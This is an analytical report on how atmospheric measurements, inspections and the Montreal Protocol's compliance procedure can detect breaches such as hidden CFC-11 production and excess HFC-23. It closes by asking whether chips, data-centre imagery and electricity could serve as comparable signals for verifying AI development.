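New stations would add little if the old ones closed. NASA supports AGAGE, so both main networks depend on US government money. In 2025 the US administration proposed deep cuts to NOAA's and NASA's earth science programmes, according to NRDC. Environmental Health News' *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* also warned that cuts at NASA threatened data collection. NRDC noted that Congress, which has the final say on the budget, had rejected similar cuts before.

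The risk extends beyond American stations, because both networks also get their standard gases from laboratories in the United States. If that supply stopped, even stations that other countries pay for would have trouble comparing their readings over time.

Other countries have started to reduce this dependence. By July 2026, a second calibration centre, in Europe, had funding, and the Chinese centre was in development. Neither can replace decades of continuous measurements, and scientists will have to compare the new standards with the old ones while both are still available.

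The treaty's own reserves offer little protection. The $500,000 for evaluating sites in 2025 and 2026 came from the cash balance of the Montreal Protocol's trust fund. That balance was $4.7 million at the end of 2025, and the secretariat expected it to fall to between $3.4 million and $3.9 million by the end of 2026, depending on how many countries paid their contributions. If nothing changes, the balance will drop below the required reserve by 2031, around the time instruments might be installed at the first of the Multilateral Fund's pilot stations.

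## What atmospheric measurements cannot show

The United States emitted about 4.5 kt of CFC-11 in 2014, 18 years after the Montreal Protocol ended production in developed countries. Eastern China emitted about 5.0 kt in 2019, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. As far as anyone knows, the American gas came from old foam and equipment and broke no limit, because the treaty restricts production and consumption, not emissions. Some of the Chinese gas was probably made illegally. The two totals are too similar to show which one included gas from illegal production.

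To show that a country broke its limit, an investigator has to establish several things besides the amount emitted:

1. Someone made the gas recently, so it did not just leak from old products.
2. The amount made, which is usually more than the amount that escaped.
3. Where the factory was and, if the gas crossed a border, which country imported it.
4. The gas was not for an exempt use, such as feedstock.
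5. The country's total for that calendar year was above its limit.

### From emissions to production

Only part of the CFC-11 that goes into insulating foam escapes while factories are making the gas and the foam. To estimate production, analysts divide the extra emissions by the share that escapes:

production = extra emissions ÷ share that escapes during manufacture

If a third of the gas produced escapes, the extra 7 kt emitted each year from eastern China implies production of 21 kt a year, with the other 14 kt still in the foam. The next table repeats the calculation with other shares.

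| Share that escapes | Production (kt a year) | Left in foam (kt a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (aerosols, solvents) | 7 | 0 |
| 45% | 16 | 9 |
| One third | 21 | 14 |
| 25% | 28 | 21 |
| 12% (appliance foam) | 58 | 51 |

The scientific panel puts emissions at 25 to 45 per cent of production for insulating foam. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 25 kt a year of unreported production would add about 3 kt a year to emissions, or 12 per cent of production, if it went into appliances such as refrigerators, and 8 kt if workers sprayed it onto buildings. Investigators therefore need to know which products contained the gas before they can work out how much was produced.

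The estimate of extra emissions also has an error of ±4 kt. If a third of production escaped, that error means production could have been anywhere from 9 to 33 kt a year.

The formula also becomes less accurate over time, because the new foam starts to leak. If factories made 21 kt every year and the foam lost 3 per cent of its gas annually, the foam from earlier years would be adding about 2 kt a year by the sixth year. Extra emissions would then be 9 kt, and an analyst who divided by a third would estimate production at 27 kt instead of 21 kt.

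### Estimates of hidden CFC-11 production

TEAP estimated that factories made 320 to 700 kt of undisclosed CFC-11 between 2007 and 2019, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*, a web page on the case. The yearly ranges behind this total are:

| Years | Production (kt a year) | Total (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 10–40 | 60–240 |
| 2013–2018 | 40–70 | 240–420 |
| 2019 | 15–40 | 15–40 |

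The scientific panel's range is wider. Its 2022 assessment, on NOAA's website, estimates that unreported production added 146 to 1,320 kt to the CFC-11 bank between 2012 and 2019. Adding the 120 to 440 kt of excess emissions in those years gives total production of about 270 to 1,760 kt. The low figure combines the lowest estimate of excess emissions with 45 per cent of production escaping, and the high figure combines the highest estimate with 25 per cent escaping.

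The top of that range is hard to believe. It would mean making about 220 kt a year for eight years, more than half of the world's peak production in the late 1980s, without any government reporting it.

Most of the width of the range comes from uncertainty about how much gas old products should have been leaking. In TEAP's model, these leaks fall steeply after 2010, which leaves a large excess to be attributed to new production. But Chipperfield and colleagues report that if old chillers (the large cooling machines in big buildings) are assumed to last longer, the expected leakage comes close to the earlier trend in emissions. The excess would then be near the low end of the range.

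The starting date also depends on the assumed atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11. With a lifetime of 52 years, measured emissions were within the range of TEAP's model only until 2005. With a lifetime of 60 years, they stayed within it until 2011, and most of the production that TEAP assigned to 2007–2012 might never have happened. Even if it did happen, some of it may not have broken a production limit, because the complete ban for developing countries began only in 2010.

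Liu and colleagues argue that TEAP and others have overestimated unreported production. They allowed the lifespans of buildings and appliances to vary much more than earlier models did, and calculated that the world would have emitted 43 kt a year in 2014–2018 without any unreported production, with a range of 26 to 56 kt. The atmospheric estimate is 69 ± 10 kt. The two ranges nearly overlap, so the level of emissions alone is weak evidence of new production. The timing is much stronger evidence, because demolition would not explain the sudden fall in 2019.

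Chipperfield and colleagues estimate unreported production in eastern China at 118 kt, with a range of 74 to 165 kt. This assumes that production began after 2012 and had ended by 2019, an average of about 20 kt a year. Even the top of the range is well below TEAP's global estimate of 240 to 420 kt for the same six years. Factories elsewhere may have made the rest, or TEAP may have assumed too little leakage from old products.

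### Gas and goods that cross borders

A gas may escape in a different country from the one where it was made. Suppose a plant in country A secretly makes 21 kt of CFC-11, of which 1 kt escapes at the plant and another 6 kt escapes when foam makers use it.

| What happens to the gas | Emissions during manufacture | Production | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam makers in A use it, and the foam stays there | A: 7 kt | A: 21 kt | A: 21 kt |
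| A exports 20 kt in drums to foam makers in B | A: 1 kt, B: 6 kt | A: 21 kt | A: 1 kt, B: 20 kt |
| Foam makers in A use it and export the foam to B | A: 7 kt | A: 21 kt | A: 21 kt |

If country A exports drums of CFC-11 to country B, most of the emissions come from B, although A made all the gas. Both countries have broken a limit, but a station that detected only B's emissions would not reveal A's factory. If A exports finished foam, B will emit CFC-11 for decades without breaking any limit, because the treaty does not count gas inside a manufactured product.

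In eastern China, the parallel changes in carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 suggest that plants there were making CFC-11 as well as foam. Investigators have less evidence about the source of emissions elsewhere. The 2022 assessment mentions evidence of significant recent CFC-11 emissions from the Arabian and Indian subcontinents, but these could come from old foam, local production or imported gas.

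The best data for India come from a two-month aircraft campaign in the summer of 2016. Researchers estimated from 175 air samples that the country was emitting 1.7 kt a year (range 0.8 to 3.1 kt), and concluded that India could not have been a main cause of the global rise. Flights from one summer can't show whether India's emissions had changed since 2012, or where the gas was made.

Customs records can show where a declared shipment came from. For smuggled gas, investigators need to seize cylinders and test their contents. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3* recalls that the parties had asked one another to send the secretariat information on illegal trade. The 2024 essay *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* reports that a 2023 workshop suggested independent checks on importers and exporters.

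### Gas that has not escaped

A country can exceed its production limit before any station could detect it. One production route that TEAP considered likely was a plant able to make 50 kt of CFC-11 a year. If such a plant ran at full capacity to supply refrigerator factories, and 12 per cent of the gas escaped, it would add 6 kt a year to global emissions. Global monitoring can't reliably detect a rise of less than about 10 kt. Gas in sealed drums would be even harder to detect, since almost none of it escapes until someone uses it.

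Emissions can also continue after production has stopped. In July 2021 the scientific panel told the parties that CFC-11 emissions in 2019 came from foam and equipment made before 2010, from products made illegally since then, and from any continuing production. It lacked the data to say how much came from each, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–17 July 2021* (2021). TEAP's estimate of 15 to 40 kt for 2019 likewise does not separate gas made that year from gas that factories took from recent stocks. If a foam maker used a drum of CFC-11 in 2019 that was made in 2018, the emissions occurred in 2019 but the production breach occurred in 2018. An inspector would have to see the stocks and the plant's records to tell the difference.

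### Lawful and natural sources

CFC-11 is one of the easier gases to interpret because it has no significant natural source. The oldest air scientists have extracted from polar snow contains no detectable CFC-11, which rules out volcanoes, for example, as a significant source.

A lawful source of CFC-11 can spoil the measurements. Local contamination has made the CFC-11 readings from Shangdianzi, near Beijing, unusable since mid-2011. When the United States asked about data from China in 2021, the scientific panel explained that the monitoring station there was in a building constructed with CFC-11.

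Many other controlled gases leak from legal chemical production. TEAP has identified 24 chemical processes that probably each emit more than 1,000 tonnes a year, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol*. A molecule of CFC-113a is the same whether it leaked from a permitted feedstock plant or an illegal one. The essay estimates that unregulated fluorochemical production emits the equivalent of almost 870 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That total includes the unexpected CFC-11 and CFC-12, as a stand-in for illegal production, but also by-products and feedstock leaks that the treaty does not limit. It therefore can't be used to measure cheating, though it is a reasonable measure of the harm to the climate.

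Illegal use of methyl bromide is even harder to detect, because most of the gas now comes from natural sources. According to NOAA, its concentration varied between 6.5 and 6.9 ppt from 2016 to 2020, with no clear trend. The difference of 0.4 ppt is about 7,000 tonnes of gas, so illegal use of several hundred tonnes could not be distinguished from natural variation.

Almost 99 per cent of the methyl bromide that countries report making is for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which is exempt. A farmer who illegally fumigates a field with it releases the same gas as a port that legally fumigates timber. When Sri Lanka reclassified its methyl bromide as quarantine use, air measurements could not have shown whether the new classification was correct. An auditor would need the fumigators' sales and treatment records to check it.

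HFC-23 is a partial exception, because governments report its emissions directly. But even a clear gap between reported and measured emissions doesn't prove a breach, because the treaty doesn't set a percentage of HFC-23 that plants must destroy.

### Annual limits and late results

The treaty's limits apply to calendar years, but atmospheric estimates are most reliable as averages over several years. This matters less for CFC-11, because any new production for ordinary uses has been illegal since 2010. An HFC limit, by contrast, is above zero and covers the weighted total of many gases, so an investigator would need to know how much of each gas the country made and traded that year. Emissions are a poor substitute for these figures, because an air conditioner that leaks today may contain refrigerant that the country imported ten years ago, before it had an HFC limit.

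The results also arrive late, so a workshop making illegal CFC-11 in 2013 would have had about five years to sell its stock and close. Confirming that a problem is over also takes time. In July 2021, when it had data only to 2019, the scientific panel said the fall suggested that emissions were "being controlled", but that it needed more years of data to be sure.

### Firms, owners and intent

A single large plant, as described by TEAP, could produce 21 kt a year using less than half its capacity. Very small plants, which TEAP also considered a likely source, make between 0.1 and 2 kt a year each, so producing the same amount would take between 11 and 210 of them. The distant stations would record much the same plumes from one large plant as from many small ones in the same area.

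Evidence gathered on the ground can identify firms, but it may not be complete or consistent. Liu and colleagues report that Chinese inspectors checked 1,172 companies that make polyethers, an ingredient of foam, and found that ten small ones had used some CFC-11. The inspectors also seized 29.9 tonnes of illegally made CFC-11, about half a day's output at a rate of 21 kt a year. EIA reported that more than 85 per cent of the foam companies it surveyed confirmed using CFC-11. The inspectors and EIA examined different groups of companies, and neither result is necessarily typical of the whole industry.

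Evidence of motives also has to come from people and documents. TEAP suggested that foam makers may have gone back to CFC-11 because the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, was expensive or scarce, or because they believed CFC-11 would make foam less flammable without costly fire retardants. Buyers of ready-mixed ingredients may not have known that they contained CFC-11. The government may not have known about the CFC-11 either, but production at a secret factory still counts towards the country's total.

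### Evidence for each question

After the CFC-11 case, China strengthened some of the checks that air measurements can't replace. It put 16 carbon tetrachloride producers under on-site inspection and real-time monitoring, according to EIA (2021), and introduced new laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in products. TEAP asked for production data for each market sector, which would help analysts estimate what share of the gas escapes.

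| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did global emissions rise? | Air measurements at remote stations |
| Where did the gas escape? | Frequent air measurements near the source region |
| Are firms still using the gas in new products? | Tests of foam or equipment with a known manufacturing date |
| How much did a plant make? | Plant audit, including purchases of raw materials |
| Is any of it in storage? | Inspection of stocks |
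| Did it cross a border? | Customs data from both countries, and tests of seized cylinders |
| Was the use exempt? | Audit of the feedstock user, or fumigation records |
| Did the country exceed its limit that year? | Verified production and trade data for the whole country |
| Who was responsible, and did they know? | Company records, interviews and police investigation |

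## How atmospheric evidence is used in compliance decisions

The rules for handling possible breaches of the Montreal Protocol do not mention atmospheric data. The Implementation Committee could probably consider such data, but all the cases on its recent agendas arose from figures that governments reported or from their failure to report them. When air measurements have indicated a problem, the parties have asked for studies.

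### How a case starts

The parties adopted a non-compliance procedure in 1992 and revised it in 1998. Under the current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can start in three ways:

1. Another party writes to the secretariat with its concerns and "corroborating information". The accused government normally has three months to reply, and the secretariat must pass the file to the Committee within six months of receiving the complaint.
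2. The secretariat notices possible non-compliance while preparing its data report and asks the government to explain. If the government does not reply within three months, or they can't resolve the matter, the secretariat must inform the Committee.
3. A government reports itself, because it can't comply fully despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

Scientists and campaign groups cannot start a case. According to the Ozone Secretariat, legal experts who reviewed the earlier procedure disagreed about whether the Multilateral Fund's secretariat, its agencies or "any other source" should be able to raise concerns with the Committee. The 1998 text does not give these sources that right. But the Meeting of the Parties may ask the Committee for recommendations on a possible breach, so no single government would have to make the accusation.

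The Committee has ten member countries, elected for two years. A country involved in a case can take part in the discussion but not in drafting or adopting the recommendations. The Committee looks for an "amicable solution", and the Meeting of the Parties decides what to do.

### Whether the Committee may use atmospheric data

The best argument for admitting atmospheric data is the Committee's mandate, which requires it to consider what the Secretariat sends it from the data report, along with "any other information received and forwarded by the Secretariat" about compliance. A report from the Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) fits that description. The text also doesn't limit what a government making a complaint may use as corroborating information.

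A later decision on CFC-11 supports this reading. In 2019 the parties asked any government to explain the circumstances if it learned of "information on CFC-11 emissions" indicating that it had exceeded its production or consumption limit. The parties evidently thought that emissions data could indicate a breach.

The main argument against using atmospheric evidence to open a case is based on the limits of the secretariat's power. The secretariat can act on what it learns "during the course of preparing its report", which it compiles from information that parties submit under Articles 7 and 9. On a narrow reading, it can question only figures that governments have sent in. But the phrase could equally refer to when the secretariat learns of a problem, whatever the source.

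Even the narrow reading may allow the panels' work to be used. Article 9 deals with research and the exchange of information. A footnote in the Ozone Secretariat's August 2026 compliance report refers to an informal understanding in the Committee that regular reports from the assessment panels and the World Meteorological Organization fulfil the article's requirements. A lawyer could argue that the panels' findings are therefore already part of the material the secretariat reviews. This argument is weak because an informal understanding about reporting requirements is a poor basis for accusing a government of non-compliance.

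Opponents could also cite the parties' past practice, since international lawyers treat the way parties have consistently applied a treaty as a guide to its meaning. But the parties may have left a power unused for diplomatic reasons without agreeing that it doesn't exist.

The non-compliance procedure does not appear to exclude atmospheric data, but a party or the secretariat has to bring it to the Implementation Committee. The procedure sets no standard of proof, and the Committee must only identify the facts "as best it can". For most gases, an emission estimate could justify asking a government for its plant records but could not replace them.

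### The suspension of North Korea's HCFC trade

The case against the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (North Korea) shows how far the procedure can go when a government's own data reveal a breach. The country consumed 72.27 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2019, above its limit of 70.2, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. By then the Multilateral Fund had approved about $23.6 million to help it comply with the treaty. North Korea submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023, with annual limits. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* lists what the country reported afterwards.

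| Year | Production reported (ceiling), ODP-tonnes | Consumption reported (ceiling), ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 (24.80) | 58.03 (58.00) |
| 2023 | 24.77 (0) | 57.76 (33.20) |
| 2024 | 21.61 (17.9) | 51.43 (50.7) |

North Korea's excess consumption in 2021 was equivalent to about half a tonne of HCFC-22, but the Committee still asked for an explanation. North Korea did not explain that excess or the much larger one in 2023, and it did not send a revised plan. The parties warned it in three decisions that they might cut off its supply.

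In November 2025, the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes this as the first such suspension under the treaty. North Korea had no delegation at the meeting, and the other parties approved the suspension with little debate. One delegate described it as an escalation to "hard sanctions".

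The ban could bring North Korea at least partly into compliance. Net imports supplied about 30 of the 51 ODP-tonnes it consumed in 2024, so losing all of them would bring its consumption well below the limit. It would still have to cut its production, which is also too high.

The case also shows how much the procedure depends on honest reporting. North Korea supplied all the figures that the parties used against it. The suspension lasts until the country returns to compliance "on the basis of data reported" under Article 7, or until the parties decide otherwise. In principle, North Korea could end the suspension by reporting lower figures, whether or not they were true.

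### The CFC-11 decisions

The parties responded very differently to the unexpected CFC-11 emissions. Their first decision came in November 2018, six months after scientists published the finding. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, they expressed "serious concern" and asked the SAP and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) for reports on the emissions and their possible sources. They also asked the secretariat for an overview of how the parties check compliance, and asked all governments to enforce the phase-out and disclose any "potential deviations" that might have contributed to the emissions. The decision refers to "relevant regions" but names no country.

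Before the second decision, in November 2019, Rigby and colleagues had traced much of the increase to eastern China, but the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text of Decision XXXI/3 names no country. The parties asked for more work on CFC-11 banks, the supply of raw materials and the motives for illegal production. They also asked the SAP for ways to tell them about preliminary signs of unexpected emissions, presumably so that they could learn of them before a journal article was published.

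The request for explanations in the 2019 decision closely follows the procedure's wording on self-reporting, except that a government describes the circumstances it considers to be the cause of "the unexpected CFC-11 emissions" instead of "its non-compliance". A government could therefore answer without admitting a breach, and the decision left each government to judge whether the request applied to it.

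No party appears ever to have been found in breach over the CFC-11 emissions. The Committee discussed a paper on possible ways to deal with illegal production and trade, but only in general terms and not as a case against anyone. The later decisions listed after XXXI/3 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Global and regional atmospheric monitoring of controlled substances* concern the monitoring network.

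The parties had been willing to name China before. In 2005 they adopted a decision on its potential non-compliance in 2004 with a limit on other CFCs, and requested a plan of action, according to an index from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. They also name countries for much smaller matters. In November 2025 they declared Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe to be in non-compliance because their data were a month late, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025).

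The extra CFC-11 from eastern China came to about 7,000 ODP-tonnes a year, almost 300 times North Korea's excess consumption in 2023. But North Korea's excess could be calculated by simple subtraction, while to establish a Chinese breach the Committee would have had to estimate hidden production from emissions, with a very wide margin of error. China was also reporting inspections and arrests, so other governments could reasonably have thought that an accusation would achieve little.

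### HFC-23 and "to the extent practicable"

Atmospheric evidence should carry more weight for HFC-23, because the duty in Article 2J concerns the by-product gas itself. The secretariat and campaigners disagree about how much destruction "to the extent practicable" requires.

In 2025 Executive Secretary Megumi Seki told reporters that neither the treaty nor any decision defines the phrase. Seki said the secretariat would understand a party to have met the duty as long as it reported destroying some HFC-23 at each plant. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* also quotes Seki as saying that the secretariat takes the reported amounts at "face value" and that no cases were under investigation.

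Taken literally, this would let a plant that generated 1,000 tonnes comply by burning one tonne. That is hard to reconcile with the words "to the extent", which imply that plants should destroy as much as they reasonably can. Avipsa Mahapatra of the campaign group EIA argued that "practicable" means technologically feasible, regardless of cost.

The dispute over cost may not matter much in practice, because near-total destruction looks practicable under either reading. According to figures China gave the UN in 2017, running an incinerator costs $5 to $9 per kilogram of HFC-23 destroyed, or about 30 to 60 cents per tonne of CO2 equivalent. Many Chinese plants had already recovered the cost of the equipment through carbon credits. In January 2024, China's environment ministry proposed a standard of 99.99 per cent destruction in draft rules.

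A numerical limit would make the atmospheric evidence much more useful. If the parties adopted the 0.1 per cent limit that the United States and the Multilateral Fund already use, China's HCFC-22 plants together could emit only about 1 kt a year. Estimated emissions from eastern China alone were about 5.6 kt in 2023, and other known sources could not easily account for the difference.

The parties have not set such a limit. They have adopted four decisions in four years:

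| Decision | Requested from the panels | Voluntary for governments |
|---|---|---|
| XXXV/7 (2023) | Reports on HFC-23 emissions | |
| XXXVI/3 (2024) | Updated reports and a comparison of best practices | Monitor the gas, study the gap, describe how they calculate emissions |
| XXXVII/2 (2025) | Another update, with more analysis of the gap | Describe their methods if they had not yet done so, report how much plants generated, captured, destroyed and stored |
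| November 2026 | More analysis from the SAP | Share emission estimates based on observations |

The wording also became milder. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3*, the parties noted "with concern" that measured HFC-23 was substantially higher than expected from reports and recalled the duty in Article 2J. A year later they left out both statements and recognised "with appreciation" parties' "concerted efforts".

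Delegations at the November 2025 meeting argued over whether to mention China. One wanted the panels to provide more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China since about 2015. Others objected to singling out a region, and after two days of talks the negotiators removed the reference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. China said it was working with researchers to find the sources. It also asked why other parties weren't investigating their own emissions and why the United States was delaying publication of its data.

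In practice, such decisions need consensus, so a government that attends the talks can usually keep its name out of them. The November 2026 decision is a small improvement, but the governments with the largest discrepancies have the least reason to volunteer their estimates.

The compliance system identifies even very small excesses in reported figures. The secretariat's August 2026 report lists Samoa for exceeding its HFC limit by about 8,100 CO2-equivalent tonnes. The difference between eastern China's measured HFC-23 emissions and China's national report for 2023 was about 69 million CO2-equivalent tonnes, but the secretariat's summary of compliance issues does not include it.

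### Whether informal pressure is enough

CFC-11 is the best example of informal pressure working. Global emissions fell sharply in the year after the discovery, without a formal case. In a November 2018 article by Battesti (2018), Mahapatra praised China's "unprecedented enforcement actions" and the parties' quick response. An accusation might have made Chinese officials more defensive and less willing to share what their inspectors found. But production may already have been declining before the publicity, so diplomacy may not explain the whole drop in emissions.

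The evidence from HFC-23 is weaker. NRDC points out that measured emissions began to decline after the gap became public in 2020. But the treaty's requirement to destroy the gas also took effect that year, and China issued its own instructions to plants in 2021, so publicity was only one possible cause. Emissions from eastern China then stopped falling, and the global gap is still more than 10 kt a year. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports growing frustration among delegates, some of whom feared lasting damage to trust between the parties.

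The results may differ because China could blame the CFC-11 on small firms that were breaking Chinese law. It could close them without admitting that officials had approved false figures. HFC-23 comes mainly from large, declared plants that government experts inspect every year, so correcting the plants' figures could mean admitting that the inspections had failed.

Informal pressure also left some of the CFC-11 damage unaddressed. Three years after the discovery, EIA (2021) complained that the scale of the unexpected emissions and the size of the bank were still unknown. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* cites a suggestion that governments could destroy old banks to make up for unreported production. The parties could have asked for such a plan in a formal case, but they did not ask for one in the two CFC-11 decisions.

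A formal case would not necessarily have been faster. The trade suspension against North Korea came six years after its 2019 breach, and the country was still over its ceilings in 2024. Trade sanctions would also be much harder to use against China, which makes more than two-thirds of the world's HCFC-22, because many of the governments imposing a ban would be cutting off their own suppliers.

The Committee can do a lot without sanctions. It could ask China for the plant-by-plant figures that are voluntary on the reporting form, request a plan with dates, and visit factories if China invited it. Any government could start this process by filing a complaint with the SAP's reports attached, and the Committee would have the file within six months.

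## Whether AI governance has a comparable physical signal

Companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly report on themselves, as governments do under Article 7. Researchers have therefore looked for things that outsiders could measure without a company's help, such as the chips, buildings and electricity that large AI models need, but none of these is as good a signal as a long-lived gas.

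### Five properties of the atmospheric signal

Scientists could detect the unreported CFC-11 because the gas has five useful properties:

1. Its release is hard to avoid, because some escapes during manufacture.
2. It persists, so scientists can detect a release long after it happens.
3. It spreads beyond borders. A station in South Korea can measure gas from China without China's permission.
4. It has few other sources, apart from old products.
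5. A conservation law ties its concentration to a quantity. The gas breaks down at a roughly known rate, so scientists can convert parts per trillion into tonnes.

Some controlled gases lack one or more of these properties (most methyl bromide is natural, for example), and even CFC-11 measurements only detect emissions, which do not always breach the Protocol. The next table applies the same tests to four possible signals of AI development.

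| Signal | Hard to avoid? | Persists? | Detectable from abroad? | Few other sources? | Tied to the amount of computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture and sales | Yes | Yes, for years | Only through business and customs records | Mostly | Gives the maximum possible |
| Data-centre buildings and cooling | Mostly | Buildings do, heat does not | Yes, by satellite | No | Roughly, through heat |
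| Electricity demand | Yes | No | Rarely | No | Roughly |
| Behaviour of released models | No | While people can use the model | Yes | No | No |

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them, much as few plants could make CFCs. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined capacity rose faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

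Chips last for years, so analysts can keep a running total of them, as they do for the CFC-11 bank. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many chips each country has. These estimates rely on records, so they are closer to the Article 7 reports than to air measurements. A chip gives off nothing that a foreign monitoring station could detect, and customs records will omit a smuggled chip or list it in the wrong country.

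The closest physical signal in AI governance is the heat that data centres produce. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove, so the size of that equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. The heat soon disperses, leaving no build-up to measure later. Archived satellite images partly make up for this, much like the old air stored in tanks at Cape Grim.

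The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise these sites. A data centre usually has cooling fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, whereas a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. The study examined sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found that companies' announcements did not always match the activity there. It covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW), because smaller ones may be inside ordinary city buildings.

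Electricity demand is a weaker signal because many other things use electricity. A large AI site in China might draw 170 MW, but the country uses more than a million MW on average, so national statistics would not reveal the site. A grid operator could see the site's demand, but a foreign government usually could not.

Anyone with access to a released model can test what it can do. The results do not show how much computing went into the model, because better data and methods can produce the same ability with fewer chips. A company can also keep a model to itself. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that in November 2026 OpenAI had an internal model that scored better on one basic measure than its best public model.

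### What outsiders worked out about Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares it with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Satellite images in the paper show three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings at Horinger. The paper leaves out one group because it has few cooling towers, and AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary ones.

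The estimate for the rest took several steps. The allowance for empty racks comes from *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's directory.

| Step | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the power that four buildings can supply to computers | Number and size of cooling units in satellite images | 286 MW |
| Allow for empty racks | Reported occupancy of about 76% in the area | about 217 MW |
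| Leave out a building that is not yet running | Satellite images and a local government notice | about 170 MW |
| Identify the chips | Estimates of Huawei's sales four months before each building opened | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Convert to H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures about performance | 81,000 |

Satellite images also helped date each building's opening. In June 2025, coloured smears around one building's cooling fans indicated that the fans were turning. In March 2026, vapour was rising from that building's cooling towers, while a crane still stood over a second building. By May the second building's fans were moving too, and cars were parked outside. But the images could not show which chips were inside or how many racks were empty, so the estimate also depends on what Huawei and local officials disclosed.

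The 90 per cent range for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million, about 14 times the central estimate for Horinger. If that figure is right, Colossus 2 is between 8 and 31 times as large as Horinger, so there is little doubt which is bigger. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody could tell from this estimate whether Horinger complied.

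Mistaking the type of chip could cause an even larger error. One Nvidia B200 performs about as well as 2.5 H100s. If each B200 draws 1,000 watts and other equipment adds 74 per cent to that, 170 MW could run about 98,000 of them. They would match about 240,000 H100s, three times the estimate for Horinger, while giving off the same amount of heat.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that 80 per cent of the group's power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Omaha, the cooling model gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied. In other comparisons, its results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values, but the analysts had already adjusted the model to fit those values. They also once misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a site of that size.

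Some regional gas estimates, such as those for HFC-125 in Germany, have errors at least as large. The bigger difference is that scientists can measure the world total for a gas independently, so they know how much of it their regional estimates miss. Epoch AI's catalogue covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 per cent range, 30 to 79 per cent), but that world total is based on estimated chip sales, so it would leave out any chips missing from the sales estimates.

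A hidden site would also be hard to notice in total chip sales. Companies have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, according to figures in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and a secret data centre the size of Horinger would account for only 0.4 per cent of them. Epoch AI has yet to locate about half of the world's computing capacity, and most of that half is presumably legal but uncatalogued.

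### What chips and buildings cannot reveal

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show what its chips were computing. California's AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Horinger's chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they could reach that threshold in about 18 days. If they instead spent those 18 days running an existing model to answer customers' questions, the cooling towers would look much the same from above.

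The owner of a data centre may not be its user either, because cloud companies rent out computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could have remote access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud providers do not publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it adopts something like banks' "know your customer" checks.

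Copying is a more basic problem because a trained model is a set of files, and someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere on far fewer chips than it took to train. Each additional tonne of CFC-11 has to be manufactured, but a model can be copied without more training, so a limit on training does not limit the number of copies. Heat and power use at the original data centre do not show whether copies exist.

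The computing needed for a given ability is also falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, in which the requirement halves every 6 to 8 months. If it halves every 8 months, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about an eighth as many two years later, well below California's threshold. The equivalent for the Montreal Protocol would be a tonne of CFC-11 becoming eight times as harmful in two years while the treaty's limits stayed the same.

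The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance is falling at an uncertain rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and data published between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the requirement fell about 44-fold in six years, or halved roughly every 13 months. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, though, so the rate for leading models could be quite different.

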